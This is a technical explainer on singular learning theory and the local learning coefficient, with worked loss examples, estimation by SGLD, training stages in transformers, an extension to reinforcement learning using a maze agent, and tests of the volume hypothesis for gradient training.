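Random draws almost never land near a trained network, so they reveal little about the region around the parameters that training reaches. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with that region. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed gap from the optimum narrows. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted λ from a whole model to the neighbourhood of one parameter setting, as the local learning coefficient (LLC).

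### Why networks break the rules of classical statistics

Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which every parameter setting gives a different probability distribution and every small change to the parameters has a detectable effect. The Fisher information matrix measures this effect, which in a regular model is not zero in any direction. The loss around a minimum is therefore bowl-shaped, rising with the square of the distance in every direction.

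Networks are singular models, which means that they violate these conditions. The policy σ(w1·w2) violates both. Every point on a hyperbola w1·w2 = c gives the same policy, so the parameters are not unique and the Fisher information is zero in the direction tangent to the hyperbola. At the origin it is zero in every direction, because the derivatives of w1·w2, which are w2 and w1, are both zero there.

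Suppose this network has to predict the tosses of a fair coin. When w1·w2 is small, its excess loss is about (w1·w2)²/8. The minimum is the pair of crossing axes from the earlier example, so the loss around it is not shaped like a bowl. A minimum is singular, or degenerate, if the second derivatives of the loss vanish along at least one direction. The loss may be perfectly flat in that direction, or it may rise more slowly than a square, for instance as a fourth power.

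### How the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ A × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here A is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. (All logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.) λ is d/2 in a regular model with d parameters and lower at a singular minimum. When m = 1, making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the volume by 100^λ. Lau and colleagues also explain that specifying the low-loss region takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance halves.

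On the square where w1 and w2 both run from −1 to 1, the loss w1² + w2² is below ε inside a disc of radius √ε and area πε. When ε = 0.0001, the area is about 0.00031. The area is proportional to ε, so the local learning coefficient λ is 1.

For the loss (w1·w2)², the condition is that the product lies within √ε = 0.01 of zero. If w1 itself is within 0.01 of zero, any w2 will do. Otherwise w2 has to be within 0.01/|w1| of zero. Adding up these strips gives an area of

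4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

which is about 0.224, some 700 times larger than the disc. So λ = ½ and m = 2. The gap widens as the tolerance tightens, and at ε = 0.000001 the ratio is about 10,000.

The logarithm comes from the crossing of the axes. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) calculates λ and m for a family of losses that includes this one. On the axes, λ is ½ everywhere, but m is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. A policy with w1·w2 = 0.5 also has λ = ½ and m = 1, so the coin toss's eightfold advantage over it doesn't come from a lower λ. The advantage grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks. Requiring the products to match to within a millionth instead of a hundredth would raise it only to about 21-fold.

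λ is roughly half of an effective parameter count. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for losses that are a sum of separate terms: a direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes ½, one in which it rises as a fourth power contributes ¼, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives λ for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. In the typical case, a hidden unit with d incoming and p outgoing weights contributes (d + p − 1)/2, where the −1 comes from the unit's rescaling symmetry. If several units do the same job, λ drops further, because only distinct units count.

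### Curvature, λ and volume

Researchers use the word "flat" for at least three different properties. One is low curvature, which they read off the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The others are a low λ and a large volume at some fixed tolerance. On the same square, they come apart:

| Loss | Second derivatives at the origin | λ | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
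| w1² + w2² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.00031 |
| 100 × (w1² + w2²) | 200 and 200 | 1 | 0.0000031 |
| 0.0001 × (w1² + w2²) | 0.0002 and 0.0002 | 1 | 3.14 |
| w1² | 2 and 0 | ½ | 0.040 |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 0 and 0 | ½ | 0.037 |
| (w1·w2)² | 0 and 0 | ½ (m = 2) | 0.224 |
| w1² × w2⁴ | 0 and 0 | ¼ | 0.76 |

The last three losses have the same Hessian at the origin, with every entry zero, but not the same λ. Conversely, making a bowl 100 times steeper divides the area by 100 but doesn't change λ. The very shallow bowl in the third row has the highest λ in the table and the largest area. The valley w1² has a lower λ, but its area is larger than the shallow bowl's only at tolerances below about 0.000000016.

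At a regular minimum, the volume V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). At a singular minimum, the determinant is zero, so the formula fails.

Curvature also depends on the choice of parameters. With the loss (w1·w2 − 2)², the settings (1, 2) and (0.1, 20) give the same policy, but the second derivatives with respect to w1 and w2 add up to 10 at the first and about 800 at the second. The local learning coefficient λ is ½ at both. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables don't affect λ, and Cullen and colleagues call this its main advantage over Hessian measures.

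Scherlis and Belrose measured volume at a fixed cutoff. On a graph of log V against log ε, this is the height of the curve at one point, while λ is the slope of the curve as ε goes to zero. They chose the height because they wanted to compare networks that have little in common and are not at a minimum of the loss.

### The trade-off between fit and complexity

λ matters for learning because of a theorem about Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w) and reweights every parameter setting by how well it explains n examples. The result is the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) × exp(−n L_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average loss on the examples. To find the weight of a whole region, we integrate this expression over it. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n, Watanabe's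 formula is

F ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. A rough derivation takes only a few lines. The factor exp(−n L_n(w)) falls to about a third of its peak once the loss exceeds its minimum by 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly the peak, exp(−n L_n(w*)), times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of this product is the formula.

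Given enough examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region with the lower λ when two regions fit equally well. That region also generalizes better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the learner's expected excess loss on new data is λ/n, where n is the number of examples. A regular model with a million parameters has a λ of 500,000, so with ten million examples its expected excess loss is 0.05. If λ were 500, it would be 0.00005.

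When the fits differ, the outcome depends on n. Suppose region B has a loss lower than region A by δL = 0.01, but a λ higher by δλ = 10. B's advantage, n × δL, grows in proportion to n, while its handicap, δλ × log n, grows much more slowly. They balance at a sample size n* that satisfies

n*/log n* = δλ/δL = 1,000

which gives n* ≈ 9,100. The switch is abrupt. With 8,000 examples A is about 19,000 times more probable than B, and with 10,000 examples B is about 2,700 times more probable than A. The prior has little influence on this: if it were 100 times less dense around B, n* would only move to about 9,600. A Bayesian learner should therefore start with simple, inaccurate solutions and jump to more complex and accurate ones as data accumulate. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the formula with regret in place of loss.

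A minimum with lower λ is guaranteed to be more probable only when n is large enough, and 10,000 examples can be too few. With that many examples the relevant tolerance is 0.0001, and the shallow bowl in the table still has far more volume at that tolerance than the valley w1². If both were minima of equal loss under a uniform prior, the bowl would be about 60 times more probable despite its higher λ.

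### Estimating λ by adding noise

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. For the rest, Lau and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when noise jostles the parameters. They sample parameters around a trained network w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

The number β weakens the influence of the data, and theory recommends β = 1/log n. The last term acts like a spring of strength γ that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

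λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

This works because the volume of parameter space with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ. The sampled excess losses therefore have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) × exp(−nβε), with mean λ/(nβ). For example, around the minimum of w1² + w2² with nβ = 1,000, the average excess loss is 0.001, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the parameters slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose exact λ values are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

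They also applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on test images, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also highlights that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so the estimates are only meaningful for comparing runs.

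Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the correct distribution require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this requirement when N exceeds 1. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known λ. Plain SGLD's estimates could be right on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. They were accurate at typical minima and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter were more reliable. One of them also fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

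For large language models, the absolute values of the estimates are hard to believe. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues could not use the recommended β because sampling became unstable, and the estimates change with β. The spring probably contributes to the problem too. With their settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction in which the loss has a second derivative of 1 adds only about 0.045 to the estimate, where a regular direction should add 0.5. The paper therefore compares only checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the same model, using the same settings.

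### Stages in the training of transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of two small transformers. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure between boundaries.

The first transformer was a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps it learned which token tends to follow which, and came within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for predictions of that kind. Between steps 900 and 6,500 it began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four tokens. From step 6,500 to 17,000, over two stages, it formed an induction circuit. This is a pair of attention heads in successive layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came next then will come next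 again. Over the same two stages, the model's predictions late in a text improved relative to its early ones. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. For the first 1,000 steps it ignored the examples and always guessed zero, the best single guess. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalization layer shrank to zero.

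The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, as did all five stages of the regression model. In the regression model, statistics based on the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries. This is reasonable evidence that the LLC measures something real that curvature does not. However, the number of boundaries depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve, and they searched for changes after drawing the boundaries. The networks were also still learning, so they were not at minima, where λ is defined. Hoogland and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why the estimates remain stable away from minima.

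The results also fit the Bayesian picture only in part. The LLC fell during the third stage of the language model and, strikingly, during the third and fourth stages of the regression model. A Bayesian learner that trades simplicity for accuracy would show a rising LLC. A fall at constant loss also lowers the free energy, but the formula doesn't explain why it should happen late in training. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the vanishing normalization weights account for part of the fall in the regression model, because they make the output insensitive to many other parameters.

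Cullen and colleagues apply the same idea to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data early and begins to generalize only much later, often suddenly. They trained small networks on modular addition. Their formulas give the generalizing solution a lower λ than the memorizing one, and the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization during training.

### Complexity and compression

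If λ measures complexity, networks with a low λ should be easy to compress. Urdshals and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sending data. The sender first transmits a model from an agreed family, to limited precision, and then sends the n examples in a code based on that model. If the family contains the true source of the data, some such scheme produces a message that exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded amount.

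A less formal argument applies to compressing the network itself. Rounding each of the d parameters to a grid raises the loss only slightly if a grid cell fits inside the low-loss region. By this reasoning, a network needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter to keep the rise in loss below ε.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels they could round the parameters to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit accounted for at least 98% of the variation.

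The fit is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Urdshals and colleagues left out some checkpoints, which lie off the line. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, so any two measures of progress might line up about as well. Nor do the sizes match the formula, which gives less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per parameter for a λ of 500, a tolerance of 0.5 and a model of 70 million parameters. Other methods of compression gave a looser relation. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the LLC rose, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads at random gave results too erratic to compare.

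### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. The n in the formula is the number of examples, which usually stays fixed during a training run while the number of steps grows. The theorem doesn't imply that 9,100 steps would have the same effect as 9,100 examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank solutions, and treat when training moves between them as a separate question about the optimizer.

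Training with SGLD would eventually sample from the posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not match the posterior on small scales, even in principle. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does so on larger scales, between one region and another.

Larsson's analysis suggests why noisy training might favour a low λ anyway. With the loss (w1·w2)², a network on the w1 axis already has zero loss, but noise keeps moving w2 slightly away from zero. Each time, the gradient pushes w2 back and also pushes w1 towards zero. The average push on w1 is inversely proportional to the distance from the origin, so it becomes overwhelming near it, and the network ends up stuck at the origin, where the two axes cross and the multiplicity is higher. With the loss w1² × w2⁴, a network that starts on the w2 axis, where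 λ = ½, drifts to the origin, moves onto the w1 axis, where λ = ¼, and stays there.

For general losses, Larsson derives the motion that should result in the limit of small learning rates, but he does not prove that training converges to it. He also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of SGD, and that the loss is smooth in a strong sense, which rules out ReLU networks.

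*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) starts from the observation that late in training, weights drift more slowly than they would under ordinary random motion. It models this drift as diffusion through a porous material, in which λ describes the shape of the pores. Under the paper's assumptions, which include large batches, SGD settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that favours places the optimizer can easily reach. Training might therefore seldom end in a region that is hard to reach, even if the region has low loss, low λ and high probability under the ordinary posterior.

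## The learning coefficient applied to reinforcement learning

The free energy formula describes a learner that predicts labels from a fixed supply of examples. A mouse that learns from reward has no labels to tell it which move would have been best. It sees only what its own moves earned, and because its policy produces its data, the data change whenever the policy does. Elliott and colleagues extended singular learning theory to this case, then measured the LLC of mouse networks during training.

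### A posterior built from regret

Bayesian inference needs a likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, but rewards don't supply one. Elliott and colleagues use a principle from control theory to turn costs into probabilities, giving a policy with cost C a weight proportional to e^(−C). The cost of a trajectory is its regret g(τ), the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it earned.

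The data are n trajectories, along with the parameters w_i that produced each one. The plain average of their regrets would score only the policies that produced them, but the posterior also has to score candidates that have never acted. Importance weighting gets around this by counting a trajectory more heavily if the candidate w was more likely to produce it than the original policy was:

G_n(w) = (1/n) × Σ_i [ q_w(τ_i) / q_i(τ_i) ] × g(τ_i)

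Here q_i is the distribution of trajectories under w_i. The environment's factor cancels again, so the ratio depends only on how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions.

For example, suppose the two-parameter policy σ(w1·w2) earns 1 for action A and nothing for B. If a fair coin chooses the action, ten episodes might give five As and five Bs, an average regret of 0.5. A candidate policy that picks A 88% of the time picks B with probability 0.12 instead of 0.5, so each B gets a weight of 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. The candidate's estimated regret is 5 × 0.24/10 = 0.12, which equals its true regret.

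The ratios multiply over an episode, so their product can become very large in long episodes. If a candidate gives each of 64 recorded moves a probability of 0.6 where the original policy gave 0.5, the trajectory gets a weight of about 117,000. The estimate is still right on average, but a single trajectory can dominate it.

The generalized posterior puts this estimate where the loss used to be:

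p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n G_n(w)) × φ(w)

where φ is the prior. As before, a factor β can weaken the influence of the data. The exponential form is less arbitrary than it looks. Within a broad family of updating rules, it is the only one that gives the same result whether the learner takes two trajectories in turn or adds up their costs and updates once.

Training is only loosely connected to this posterior. The gradient of G_n is the REINFORCE gradient for data that other policies collected, so training and the posterior use the same objective, but they don't necessarily favour the same parameters.

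### What the theorem assumes

Elliott and colleagues prove that Watanabe's free energy formula still holds for a small region around a minimum w*, with G_n replacing the average loss and with λ and m computed from the regret. The main new assumption is that no trajectory the environment allows has negative regret.

This can fail for a slot machine that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The best expected return is 0.5, so a winning pull has a regret of −0.5 and a losing pull has a regret of 0.5. An optimal player's regrets average zero but vary from pull to pull, so the estimate G_n is noisy even at the optimum. In a deterministic environment, some policy could produce any given trajectory with certainty, so no trajectory can have a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Every trajectory of an optimal policy therefore has a regret of exactly zero, and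 the noise in G_n shrinks to zero as w approaches an optimum.

At a local minimum w0 that is not globally optimal, a finite-variance condition serves this purpose. It requires the squared difference between a trajectory's contributions to G_n(w) and G_n(w0) to be, on average, at most a constant times G(w) − G(w0). A policy that is barely worse than w0 must therefore have nearly the same regret-weighted trajectories.

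The proof also assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded region, and that the policies collecting the data converge to a suboptimal one. Finally, action probabilities must be analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero.

The grid is deterministic, so it meets the condition on regret. The theorem doesn't cover the network, both because it uses ReLU units and because its softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero. An optimal mouse has to give wasted moves a probability of zero, which this network could reach only with infinite weights. The experiment therefore tests whether the theory's predictions hold for networks that it doesn't strictly cover.

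As in supervised learning, training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, with abrupt changes in between.

### The mouse's successive policies

The environment is a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, a maze from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). In two of that paper's three environments, including Cheese in the Corner, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels kept pursuing the wrong goal in new levels unless at least about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls, leaving the open grid described earlier (13 × 13 cells including the border). A mixing parameter α sets the probability that a level starts with both the mouse and the cheese in random cells. Otherwise, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

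The network has 15 convolutional layers and receives three 13 × 13 maps, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Each training step uses 9,600 new episodes of up to 64 moves, and a run lasts 8,138 steps. Training uses REINFORCE with the Adam optimizer.

The untrained mouse moves at random. In most runs it then passes through up to three phases:

- Phase 1: it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
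- Phase 2b: it takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on such a route.
- Phase 3: it takes a shortest route to the cheese, which is optimal.

Elliott and colleagues also define a phase 2a, in which the mouse takes a shortest route to the corner and ignores the cheese. They assign a checkpoint to a phase when its action probabilities are close enough to the phase's definition. The cutoff is 15% of the largest possible distance, and modest changes to it have little effect on when phase 3 begins.

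If α = 0, the mouse never sees cheese outside the corner and learns to go to the corner. If α = 1, nothing makes the corner special and the phases that favour it do not occur. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. Phase 1 always began early. The number of steps from there to phase 2b closely followed a formula they fitted to the runs:

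−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.5, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 lengthens the wait from about 670 steps to 1,670. This makes sense, because a γ close to 1 penalises delay only slightly, and wasted moves are one of the faults of phase 1. With γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped phase 2b.

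### Opposing staircases

For the main measurements, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these values because this combination gave the largest share of runs with two transitions, so the clean three-phase pattern is partly due to that choice. The regret fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose steeply at the same times. The table gives the average LLC and its standard deviation for each phase. The other columns follow from the definitions of the phases, assuming that the mouse follows those definitions exactly.

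| Phase | Random levels on which the mouse reaches the cheese | Expected return | Regret | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2b | 29% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 126.2 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.86 | 0 | 328.7 ± 85.2 |

The theory predicts this order, which is also intuitive. A phase 1 policy doesn't have to use its input. A phase 2b policy has to detect the edges of the grid, and the cheese when it is directly above or directly to the left of the agent. A phase 3 policy has to compare the positions of the agent and the cheese in every state.

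The estimates come from the same noise-based procedure as in supervised learning, with regret in place of loss. Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 noisy steps for each checkpoint. This took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, compared with three hours for a whole training run. They collected fresh episodes with the current noisy policy at every step, which avoids huge importance weights.

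Regret is harder to use than the usual classification loss because it has an upper limit. Once noise has made a policy bad enough, further damage hardly increases regret, whereas the classification loss keeps growing as a network gets worse and so remains informative far from the trained network. Elliott and colleagues tuned their settings to avoid this problem, and also to keep the sampler from improving the policy or barely moving.

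Their settings may still have let the samples move far from the trained parameters. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in regret, and they set nβ to 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means that the noisy copies of a phase 3 network had about 0.33 more regret than the original. That rise is more than a third of the best possible return, and it makes the copies nearly as bad as a phase 2b policy. The noisy copies of phase 2b networks had about 0.13 more regret, which makes them almost as bad as phase 1. In both cases the noise undid most of the gain from the last transition. λ is defined by what happens as the tolerance goes to zero, but these estimates cover a much wider neighbourhood, where the size of the last drop in regret may largely determine the result. Repeating the estimates with a larger nβ would help to show whether it does.

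Two other results suggest that the LLC is more than regret with its sign reversed. Elliott and colleagues used the 23 of 25 runs in which all three phases appeared to test whether a phase's average LLC was a linear function of its regret, and they rejected that hypothesis (p ≈ 0.0001). They also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 are both optimal on those levels, so regret there cannot distinguish them, but the LLC curve often showed a spike or a sudden change of slope at the transition. These estimates were much noisier, but they are consistent with the idea that two networks can do equally well on a set of levels even though the local geometry around their parameters differs.

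λ may also not exist for the first two phases, since the theorem defines it at minima. A phase 1 mouse with the cheese directly above it would do better by going up slightly more often, so phase 1 is probably a plateau or a saddle point, not a minimum. The theorem would not cover phase 2b even if it were a minimum, because the finite-variance condition fails there. When the cheese is out of reach, two phase 2b policies can take different routes to the corner, with equal regret but different failed trajectories, and the condition would then require a positive number to be at most zero.

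### Drift at nearly constant behaviour

After a network enters phase 3, the LLC stays high at first, then gradually declines in the second half of the phase. The mouse already takes close to the shortest route to the cheese, so the regret can barely fall any further. Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline as gradient descent settling on simpler representations of the same solution. In terms of fibres, the network keeps moving through parameters with nearly the same return long after the return has stopped improving.

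The decline resembles the late falls that Hoogland and colleagues found in transformers, which they say existing theories do not account for. Shrinking weights partly explain the falls in transformers, but they do not explain the mouse's decline, because the overall size of its weights rose steadily throughout training, from about 70 to 77.

The growth of the weights could itself cause the fall in the estimated LLC. In the two-parameter example, the regret is 1 − σ(w1·w2). Lowering the product from 3 to 2 raises the regret by 0.07, while lowering it from 8 to 7 raises it by only 0.0006. The policies with products of 3 and 8 both pick A more than 95% of the time, but noise damages the second much less. If the mouse's preferences between moves also sharpen as its weights grow, the estimated LLC would fall without any change in how the network finds the cheese.

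The network might also be drifting among the many optimal policies, all of which are in phase 3. A mouse could change its favourite routes completely without leaving the phase or increasing its regret. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the action probabilities in each cell across checkpoints and look at how the network computes them.

### How a simple policy can outlast a better one

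In a run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still in phase 2b at step 2,000. By then it had played about 19 million episodes, with the cheese placed at random in 60% of them. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have competently walked to the corner whenever the cheese was to its right or below it, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

The Bayesian explanation is a trade-off between fit and complexity. Phase 2b stays more probable than phase 3 until n/log n exceeds δλ/δG, where δλ is the extra complexity of phase 3 and δG is the reduction in regret it brings. On this view, a suboptimal policy does not necessarily mean that the optimizer has failed, since that policy may be more probable given the data so far.

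The experimental results do not support this. With δλ ≈ 203 and δG ≈ 0.37, phase 3 should become favoured after about 4,600 trajectories, which is fewer than the 9,600 used in a single training step. The formula could match the actual delay only if β were thousands of times smaller, or if n stood for something other than the number of episodes.

No value of β explains why phase 2b occurs. A middle phase can be the most probable one only if the transition out of it adds more complexity per unit of regret saved than the transition into it. Here the ratio is about 700 for the transition into phase 2b and about 540 for the transition out, so a Bayesian learner would skip the phase. The mouse does skip it at γ = 0.99, but usually not at γ = 0.98. The test for linearity found a difference in the same direction. The estimates may be wrong, because a value of 390 for phase 3 instead of 329 would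 reverse the conclusion, and the ceiling on regret could easily hide a difference of that size.

A more mundane explanation is that a phase 2b mouse hardly ever tries the moves it needs. Only about 44 of the 9,600 episodes in a batch start with the mouse immediately to the left of randomly placed cheese. If it moves right 1% of the time, it gets the cheese on its first move in these episodes about once every two batches. From three cells away it would need three such moves in a row, which has a one-in-a-million chance. The gradient towards phase 3 is therefore weak at first and strengthens as the mouse begins to succeed, which would also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden transition. This explanation doesn't involve λ, although a more complex policy may well be harder to find by chance.

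Elliott and colleagues leave open how the posterior relates to gradient descent, and they have tested the connection in only one small environment with one architecture. The two differ in at least one case in supervised learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) examines small transformers that can solve regression problems with either a general method or a more complex one tailored to the tasks in the training data. When the number of tasks exceeds a threshold, the transformers keep the general method, even though the complex one has lower loss. If more training worked like more data for a Bayesian learner, they should eventually adopt the complex method regardless of the number of tasks.

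## Whether gradient training picks solutions by their volume

The mouse networks did not change policy when the Bayesian formula predicted, and some regression transformers kept a method that a Bayesian learner would have dropped. Training might still follow volume more loosely. The volume hypothesis is that gradient training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume among low-loss parameters. If it is true, the architecture and initialization largely determine what training produces, and the choice of optimizer matters much less. Most tests of it use supervised classification, where the data stay fixed and a "solution" is usually a network that makes no training errors.

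### Three versions of the hypothesis

In Scherlis and Belrose's strong version, training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, so if two functions have equal loss, the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks.

Some researchers consider a basin version of the volume hypothesis more realistic. In this version, the probability that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the volume of its basin, the set of starting points from which training flows to that region. For noiseless training in tiny steps, this is almost true by definition, because each starting point leads to one place. It implies that training favours large low-loss regions only if those regions also have large basins. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) gives a heuristic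 reason to expect this. If the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, even a loose relation between the size of a region and the size of its basin should preserve most of the ranking.

A third version, from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, is that among parameters that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that generalize badly. This claim is about the loss landscape, not the optimizer.

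A network with one parameter is enough to show that the three claims are different. Suppose the parameter starts uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is zero in two regions, A with width 0.1 and B with width 0.2. Training reaches A from 70% of starting points and B from the rest. A sample from the posterior lands in A a third of the time, but gradient descent lands there 70% of the time, so the strong version fails. If only A generalizes, the landscape version also fails, but gradient descent still finds a solution that generalizes 70% of the time. If only B generalizes, the landscape version holds because the solutions that generalize have twice the volume of those that don't, but gradient descent finds them only 30% of the time.

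Something like this last case may occur in grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. In the networks it studies, the high-volume solutions generalize, but gradient-based optimizers can get trapped in solutions that don't generalize.

### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko) objects that the landscape version explains little by itself, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the correct answers for unseen inputs. Reversing all the correct answers on the test inputs would leave every volume the same but turn the good solutions into bad ones. Large volumes can therefore go with good generalization only if the architecture already favours the true function. The paper concludes that simplicity bias is the real explanation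 and that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of it.

Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function, which is that function's volume. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad function fits n random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn), so the bad functions that fit have a combined volume of at most e^(−εn) on average. The true function always fits, and its volume exceeds this bound once n exceeds ln(1/p)/ε. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. With p = 2^−50 and ε = 5%, the threshold is about 690 examples, and at 900 examples the true function has about 30,000 times the volume of the bad functions that fit. A complex function with p = 2^−5,000 would need about 69,000 examples.

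*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a generalization bound for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, and we pick at random from the networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples. The chosen network's error rate is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof embeds the small network in the large one in many slightly different ways and shows that a random pick is more likely to be one of these copies than a solution that generalizes badly. Doubling W only doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

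So random selection can generalize, at least with enough data and a simple target. We need separate experiments to tell whether gradient training behaves like random selection.

### A million training runs compared with the posterior

The idea that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) approximates Bayesian inference is older than the volume hypothesis. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses training with a constant learning rate, where the parameters move towards an optimum and then bounce around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the bouncing parameters approximates the posterior near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that a true posterior sampler would also sample different minima in proportion to their Bayesian evidence, which combines fit and volume. SGD would do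 the same if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, but its noise doesn't meet these conditions.

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on whole functions. They labelled MNIST digits as even or odd and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 of them, stopping as soon as it made no training errors. They recorded its answers on 100 test images, and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers agreed. This gives 2^100 possible functions, about 1.3 × 10^30. They repeated the training a million times, each time from new random weights.

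Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as they become wider, because drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images is infeasible. They drew a million functions from the Gaussian process's posterior.

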